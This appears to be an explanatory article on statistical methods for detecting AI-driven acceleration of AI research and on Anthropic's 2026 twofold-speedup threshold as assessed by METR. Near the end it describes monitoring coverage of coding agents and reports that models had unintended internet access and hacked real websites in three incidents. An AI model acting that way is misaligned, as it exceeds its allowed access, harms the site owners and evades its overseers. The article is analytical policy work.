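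| Trial | Standard error | Smallest speedup detected with 80% power | Risk of confusing 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 0.079 | 1.25 | 3% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 0.063 | 1.19 | 1% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | 0.144 | 1.50 | 16% |

The first two trials were precise enough for an alarm meant to detect a twofold speedup, at least for the kind of people and tasks they covered. The alarm has to go off at an estimate below 2. If the true speedup is exactly 2, the estimate is as likely to fall below 2 as above it, so an alarm set at 2 would miss the speedup half the time.

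The early-2025 result is stronger evidence that developers overestimated their speedup than that AI slowed them down. The measured effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero but about 5 from the developers' estimate of a 20% time saving. METR (2025) considered the headline "Developers Overestimate Speedup" for this reason, but thought it would underplay the slowdown it had measured.

A trial that finds no significant effect may still rule out a large one. The returning developers' interval includes a multiplier of 1, but its upper end is 1.61, so chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a twofold speedup, though withheld tasks could have. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial of whether AI assistance makes code harder to maintain, had 75 participants and 80% power only for fairly large effects, so it treats its non-significant results as evidence against large effects but inconclusive about smaller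 ones. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence tests for such cases, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size.

### Why the number of developers matters

Adding tasks makes a trial more precise, but only up to a point if AI helps some people much more than others. With equal numbers of tasks in the two conditions,

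(standard error)² = (variation between developers)² ÷ developers + 4 × (variation between tasks)² ÷ tasks

Both kinds of variation are standard deviations on a log scale. The first is how much the effect of AI differs between people, and the second is how much task times vary for other reasons. If AI affected everyone equally, the early-2025 interval would imply a variation between tasks of about 0.62, which means that tasks typically took between 0.54 and 1.9 times as long as the regression predicted.

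Now suppose the variation between developers is 0.3, so about two-thirds of them have a speedup within a factor of 1.35 of the average:

| Developers | Tasks | Standard error if AI affects everyone equally | Standard error if effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 246 | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| 16 | 2,460 | 0.025 | 0.079 |
| 160 | 2,460 | 0.025 | 0.034 |

With 16 developers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.3 ÷ √16 = 0.075, however many tasks they do. A standard error of 0.109 would widen the early-2025 interval to between 4% less time and 47% more, so the slowdown would no longer be statistically significant.

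Recht (2025) criticised METR's error bars partly because they come from a regression that assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor and that the remaining errors are independent. Recht doubts both assumptions, because developers chose the order of their tasks and might have become tired or more practised as they worked. He thinks this design cannot give a precise speedup, and would report only the average times and how much they varied.

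Uneven effects alone do not make the average wrong, because METR assigned the tasks at random, but they affect how far the result applies to other developers. In their revised paper, Becker and colleagues report that grouping the errors by developer gives similar intervals, while a simulation that repeatedly redraws both developers and tasks gives somewhat wider ones. Recht's point about task order is harder to answer, because doing one task with AI could affect how long the next one takes without it.

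The trial provides little evidence about how much AI's effect varied between developers. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI slowed down 75% of them, but each developer did only about 15 tasks, so the individual estimates are very noisy. Even if AI had slowed everyone down by exactly 19%, about 71% of developers would have appeared slower and the rest faster.

### Comparing groups and comparing readings

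Showing that an effect differs between groups takes much more data than showing that it exists. Splitting a trial into two equal groups gives a difference between their results with twice the standard error of the overall result. Reducing that standard error to match the overall result's takes four times as many participants, the multiple that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for such comparisons. With two equal groups, METR's early-2025 trial would have had 80% power to detect a difference only if the speedup in one group was at least 1.56 times the speedup in the other.

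*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using software teams simulated over a year. Twelve teams are enough to detect that AI makes them release software more often, and about 48 are enough to detect a change of four percentage points in the share of releases that fail. A study would need 384 teams to have about 90% power to detect whether the effect on failed releases depends on how capable a team is. Errors in the data would raise these numbers.

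Detecting self-acceleration requires evidence that the speedup is growing, and the same arithmetic makes that evidence hard to get. Suppose evaluators repeat a trial as precise as METR's first one with each new generation of AI. They would have an 80% chance of detecting growth between two generations only if the speedup became at least 1.37 times as high. To show that growth is getting faster, they would need three trials, and for the same chance of success the later growth factor would have to be at least 1.72 times the earlier one. For example, if the speedup rose from 1.2 to 1.5 and then to 2.2, the growth factors would be 1.25 and 1.47. The second is only 1.17 times the first, so three trials would probably fail to show that growth had accelerated.

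### Repeated tests

A company that tests for an excessive speedup every month has twelve chances a year to get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% error rate and uses new data, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Testing many metrics at once also makes false alarms more likely. A company that tracked 14 independent metrics, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each time it checked them.

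The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With an error rate of 5% ÷ 12 = 0.42% per month, the risk of a false alarm over the year falls back to about 5%. But the correction lowers the power of a monthly test with 80% power to only 44%. If the speedup persists, the company still has an 82% chance of detecting it within three months, so the correction mostly delays detection.

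Analysts who look for acceleration in benchmark scores also have to trade speed against reliability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale of AI capability and used simulated data to test a method for detecting acceleration. The method fitted a line with one bend and compared the slopes before and after it. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all new models improved faster. When the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

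In the real data, the program found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the alarm threshold of 2. That difference is far too small to matter given the noise, but it determines whether the alarm goes off. Ho and colleagues recommend using such alarms to prompt further investigation, not as proof of acceleration.

### How often an alarm is right

A 5% error rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are right. That also depends on how likely a real speedup was before the test, which is called the prior probability. Imagine 1,000 trials with a prior of 10%, 80% power and a 5% error rate:

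| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speedup above the threshold | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True speedup below the threshold | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 125 alarms are right, or 64%. This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule:

probability after an alarm = (prior × power) ÷ [prior × power + (1 − prior) × error rate]

If there is no alarm, the probability of a real speedup falls from 10% to 20 ÷ 875 = 2.3%.

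The 10% is an illustration, and forecasters disagree about the real figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much within just two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of general forecasting). An alarm would be right 80% of the time with the first prior and 58% with the second. But the forecasts are from August 2025 and concern a threefold acceleration of AI progress as a whole, so the prior for twofold researcher uplift at a leading company in late 2026 should probably be higher.

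A high false-alarm rate makes an alarm much less informative. With a 10% prior, 80% power and the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found, only 19% of alarms would be right. That share is about the same for a company that runs twelve uncorrected monthly tests and reacts to any alarm during the year.

A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent of the first. An alarm with 80% power and a 5% error rate is 16 times as likely when the speedup is real as when it is not, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the speedup is real by 16. Odds of 1:9 rise to 16:9 after the first alarm and 256:9 after the second, which is a probability of 97%. Two surveys of the same staff would not be independent, because the same people would probably make the same mistakes in both.

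### Sequential tests and cumulative-sum charts

Sequential tests let an analyst look at the data as often as they like without adding to the risk of a false alarm. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the analyst calculates after each reading how much more likely all the readings so far would be under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the hypotheses are a true uplift of 2 and one of 1.5. To keep the risk of a false alarm to about 5% and that of a missed signal to about 20%, the analyst

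- sounds the alarm when the readings are 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely under an uplift of 2
- stops without an alarm when they are 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely under an uplift of 1.5
- collects another reading in all other cases.

For example, a company could run a small trial every month with a standard error of 0.2. Each trial would need about 40 tasks at the noise level of METR's first trial. A reading of exactly 2 is 2.8 times as likely if the true uplift is 2 as if it is 1.5. Two such readings give a combined likelihood ratio of 7.9, which is too low to set off the alarm, but a third raises the ratio to 22, which is high enough.

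Wald's test assumes that the true uplift stays the same throughout. A company expects it to start low and rise at some unknown time, and a cumulative-sum chart is designed to detect that. Each month, the analyst adds the amount by which the reading exceeds a reference value, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(reading) − ln(reference value))

With a reference value of 1.73 and an alarm at a total of 0.4, a chart might look like this:

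| Month | Reading | ln(reading) − ln(1.73) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | +0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.0 | +0.14 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.3 | +0.28 | 0.62 (alarm) |

The chart raises no alarm after the single high reading in month 2, but does after three in a row. If the true uplift stays at 1.5, a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every seven years, while separate monthly tests with a 5% error rate would give one every 20 months. The chart is slightly slower to detect a rise to 2, taking about 3.4 months on average, compared with 2.4 months for the separate tests.

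Ho and colleagues suggest sequential methods could make their own alarm more reliable. But new models come out irregularly, and their scores depend partly on the same benchmarks, so the readings would be less independent than those from monthly trials.

### Bias and sampling error

A larger sample reduces sampling error, which comes from chance, but does not reduce bias. Suppose that the true uplift is 1.5 and everyone overestimates it by a factor of 1.5, roughly as the developers in METR's first trial did. People's answers then centre on 2.25. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a log scale, a survey with an alarm at 2 gives these results:

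| People surveyed | Typical 95% confidence interval | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.68 to 3.02 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.00 to 2.53 | 98% |
| 1,600 | 2.18 to 2.32 | Almost 100% |

The larger survey is more precise but also more likely to give a false alarm, and none of the intervals includes the true value of 1.5. Bias in the other direction, such as from withheld tasks, makes a missed signal more likely.

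Asking more people would have made Anthropic's February 2026 survey of 16 staff more precise, but not less biased. A small randomised trial could measure the bias if it also asked participants to estimate their own uplift. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, a survey alarm for a true uplift of 2 would have to be set near 3. The small trial's uncertainty about that factor would carry over to the large survey.

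The choice of analysis can matter more than sampling error. For example, in the figures Bot Mutiny reports for METR's benchmark estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, the results of different analyses span a range about 1.5 times as wide, on a log scale, as the confidence interval. More benchmark scores would narrow the interval but would not necessarily show which analysis is right.

### The cost of each mistake

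Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake as well as its probability. If p is the probability that the true uplift is above the threshold, pausing has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a needless pause ÷ (cost of a needless pause + cost of a missed signal)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should pause when p is above 50%. If a missed signal is four times as bad as a needless pause, it should pause when p is above 20%. If a needless pause is four times as bad as a missed signal, p has to be above 80%. The 64% from the earlier example would justify a pause in the first two cases but not in the third.

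The best threshold for the alarm also depends on these costs. The next table assumes that the true uplift is either 1.5, which needs no response, or 2, which does. It also assumes a 10% prior probability that the uplift is 2, and a trial as precise as the one with METR's ten returning developers.

| Cost of a missed signal compared with a needless pause | Best alarm threshold | False alarms when the uplift is 1.5 | Missed signals when it is 2 |
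|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 2.24 | 0.3% | 79% |
| The same | 2.03 | 2% | 54% |
| 4 times as much | 1.84 | 8% | 28% |
| 10 times as much | 1.72 | 17% | 15% |
| 100 times as much | 1.46 | 58% | 1% |

In the last two rows, a probability above 9% or 1% is enough to justify a pause, so the prior of 10% already justifies one before anyone runs a trial. The trial is then used to show that continuing is safe. A more precise trial would bring the thresholds closer together and make both kinds of error rarer.

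Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed signals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-positive rate of 0.5% for new claims, because early studies set precedents in a young field and influence important decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues, who study whether AI helps people cause serious harm, consider a missed signal worse than a false alarm. They accept a 5% false-positive rate but want at least 95% power, and warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. Compared with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, adopting either the lower false-positive rate or the higher power requires about 1.7 times as many participants, and adopting both requires 2.5 times as many. The 0.5% rate suits a published claim that AI has doubled researchers' speed, but Vaccaro and colleagues'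 priorities suit a safety alarm better if a missed signal could be catastrophic.

The harm from false alarms and missed signals about self-acceleration is hard to estimate. A needless pause delays useful products, lets competitors catch up and could make people less willing to act on the next alarm, but a company can end it once better evidence arrives. A missed signal may be harder to correct, because faster progress leaves less time to notice the mistake, though it is not always disastrous. METR thinks Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

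A company can also respond in stages, running a second study with a different method after a first alarm and pausing only after a second alarm. With a 10% prior, this raises the probability that the pause is justified from 64% to 97%. But if each study has 80% power, both will detect a real speedup only 64% of the time. If AI progress has doubled its pace, a four-month second study also allows eight months' worth of ordinary progress before the company decides. The company could limit that progress by delaying its next large training run until the results are in.

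## A twofold-speedup threshold in practice: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company said in April 2026 that it was far below this threshold, and in November that it had reached it.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is level-based: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

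- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
- This is also twice the fastest pace it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
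- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The first condition compares progress with what it would be without AI assistance, and the second compares it with past progress. Anthropic revised the threshold in July because people had asked about a case that meets only the first. If AI only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, progress is faster than it would be without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the pace might never rise. The decision fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of self-acceleration, but makes the threshold harder to reach.

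In Anterola and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. It requires a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, so a forecast alone can't meet it. Google DeepMind's requires "substantially accelerating" progress but gives no number, so it is unclear whether a doubling would be enough. If progress at all three companies became three times as fast, Anthropic would probably have to declare its threshold met and OpenAI would not, while Google DeepMind's decision would depend on how it interpreted "substantially".

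### Anthropic's statements from April to September

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it judged that AI assistance was well short of doubling the pace of progress, even though its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain.

Mythos did score unusually well on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier leading models, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only one point above the line. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic did not think AI assistance had caused the jump.

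Anthropic's next major statement was its August risk report, which covered models in use on July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which corresponds to the policy's first condition.

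Anthropic also concluded that AI could not yet replace its research staff. One of its tests, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview on the capabilities index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. An index of general capability may therefore not reflect some of the improvement that matters most for self-acceleration.

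In the private version of the risk report, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below 2 was more likely to be too high than too low. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was accurate, and the company had some reason to say "not yet" because it believed the estimate was probably too high. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the methods for measuring a speedup.

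In its review, METR could find it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold and still agree that their risk was low, because Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. The most acute danger it describes is a year in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. In the policy's example of ordinary progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a thousandfold increase is

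ln 1,000 ÷ ln 9 = 3.1 years' worth of progress

and a ten-billion-fold increase is 10.5 years' worth. The lower end of the danger zone is therefore only about one and a half times the pace that triggers the warning. If progress is accelerating itself, the warning might not come very early.

Anthropic's later estimates were also below 2. Mowshowitz reports that its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and that a system card for one of its smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's effect on internal research was "in line with current trends", but this offers little reassurance if the trend has become twice as steep.

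### METR's estimate of the trend

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees, examined benchmark scores, and had data on headcount and how the company used AI. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

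| Analysis | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities index, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The threshold of 2 is close to the middle of the confidence interval on a log scale (√(1.5 × 2.8) = 2.05), so the index is good evidence that progress has accelerated but can't show whether the speedup is above or below 2. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" also rests on the redacted evidence. It was not unanimous, and Brinsa attributes it to most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

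METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Its own scores would then reflect real progress better, and 1.4 would be too low.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's line from April included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out after October 2025 and which METR counts as part of the faster period. If those models were already benefiting from the acceleration, including them in the baseline makes the earlier pace look too fast and the acceleration too small.

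A study by Epoch AI suggests a different problem with the baseline. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

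The policy compares progress with the fastest pace Anthropic has observed without significant AI assistance. If Anthropic simply moved onto the reasoning models' faster trend later than its rivals, as nostalgebraist argued, then whether it has reached the threshold depends on whose models set that baseline. Including other companies' early reasoning models would raise the baseline, and Anthropic may still be well below the threshold. If only Anthropic's own models count, METR's figure of about 2 applies.

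### Separating AI from computing power and staff

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves faster algorithmic progress, which could come from AI assistance, more researchers or more compute for experiments.

Greenblatt's formulas show how large the other changes would have to be. If training compute stayed on its usual trend and accounts for a third of ordinary progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.35 times as fast as usual for the overall pace to reach 1.9 times normal. To achieve this by hiring alone, Anthropic would need 2.35^(1 ÷ 0.55) = 4.7 times as many researchers as its usual growth would have given it, and with experiment compute alone, 6.7 times the usual amount. If Anthropic had hired that many researchers, METR would have noticed it in the headcount data.

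Smaller increases in both could still explain much of the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic had 1.5 times as many researchers and twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trends implied. Algorithms would then improve 1.5^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.71 times as fast without any AI assistance. AI would need to provide only the remaining factor of 1.38, or 37% of the acceleration in algorithmic progress on a log scale. Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute is therefore important, and it is hard to settle without Anthropic's data.

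METR calls its figure for AI's share, about 80%, a guess. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". AI must therefore be contributing mostly by helping people.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to repeat the calculation above with real numbers. METR did list what it had seen but could not describe, so readers know which parts of the argument are missing.

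Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. These facts strengthen the case for a second evaluator, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

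### The threshold met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its assessment on November 5, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

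The difference between Cotra's reading and Anthropic's may come from the policy's first two conditions. METR's estimate of about 2 compares progress with the past, which is the comparison Cotra uses. To compare it with a world without AI, an analyst has to remove the part of the acceleration that came from other causes:

speedup from AI = (recent pace ÷ earlier pace)^(AI's share of the acceleration)

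| Recent pace ÷ earlier pace | Speedup from AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

On a strict reading, progress has to be at least twice as fast as before (the first column) and at least twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central estimates meet the first condition but not the second. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast as before to meet both.

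Anthropic could therefore reasonably say that it expected a doubling but had not yet observed one. At METR's central estimates, the speedup from AI would have to rise by only 15%, from 1.74 to 2. Triggering the threshold on an expected doubling gives the company more time to prepare, which is valuable if progress could accelerate quickly. But the public can't check the expectation without the redacted forecasts.

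### The trend compared with surveys and code output

Staff surveys and code output measure researcher uplift, so they need converting before they can be compared with METR's result. This table uses Greenblatt's exponents and treats training compute as a third of ordinary progress:

| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.76 |
| Eightfold code output, second quarter | 2.83 | 1.51 |
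| The same, with Rush's corrections | 1.6 | 1.20 |
| 45-fold code output, third quarter | 6.7 | 2.23 |
| The same, with Rush's corrections | 3.8 | 1.72 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 2.95 |
| METR's assessment, with AI's share at 80% | Not measured directly | 1.74 |

The third-quarter code figures give a range that includes METR's result. This is weaker support than it appears, because the corrections are rough and Anthropic may have changed what it counts as a code contribution. The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa inferred from the earlier eightfold figure implies less acceleration than METR later found.

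The informal reports of a 12-fold uplift imply a much larger speedup than the trend shows. Self-reports have their usual biases, and converting uplift to speedup this way ignores that ideas get harder to find. Accounting for this, as Cotra does, makes a 12-fold uplift conflict less with METR's result than the table suggests.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's researchers produced the models in METR's trend with the AI tools they had at the time, while the informal reports describe the newest tools. If uplift is growing quickly, the uplift in current reports should be higher than an estimate based on the past year.

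Agreement between these methods would be more convincing if they were independent. METR looked at employee surveys and AI usage data before reaching its judgement, so it might have given a lower figure if staff had reported little benefit. The capabilities index is the most independent of the three.

### What the policy required Anthropic to do

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it was sure the model would be safe. The news site Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it saw little point in restricting itself while competitors moved ahead.

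For automated research, the July policy instead lists measures that Anthropic plans to have in place:

- It will complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious training data, and concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems.
- It will systematically test its models for misaligned behaviour, partly by examining their internal workings.
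- Its own testers will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws.
- It will publish risk reports on its progress with these measures, reviewed by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had started this work before November. It announced in April that it had launched the security projects, but the policy calls for completing them. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing all the measures.

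According to the August risk report, for common coding agents, one of Anthropic's AI monitors checked a quarter of the prompts and responses in which a model might take a consequential action. Staff manually reviewed about 50 suspicious sessions a week. A retrospective review found that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed this at the time.

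The strictest requirement is a full outside review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The policy defines such a model as one that crosses the threshold. The November statement was about expected future models and the company's overall pace, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the August report, but a full review would have to cover every section.

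The policy also recommends much stronger safeguards for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should make the same argument about malicious employees, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if its competitors do not.

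Anthropic does promise to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but this obligation lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must at least match their safeguards. Either situation would be hard to establish in late 2026, because Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks and companies keep much of the evidence about their unreleased models secret.

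Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" and decided not to release Model 2, but it did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if they cross it without apparent harm. In November, Anthropic instead declared the twofold-speedup threshold met five days after METR's assessment. But the declaration did not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model, so it is only weak evidence of how the company would respond to one that required either.
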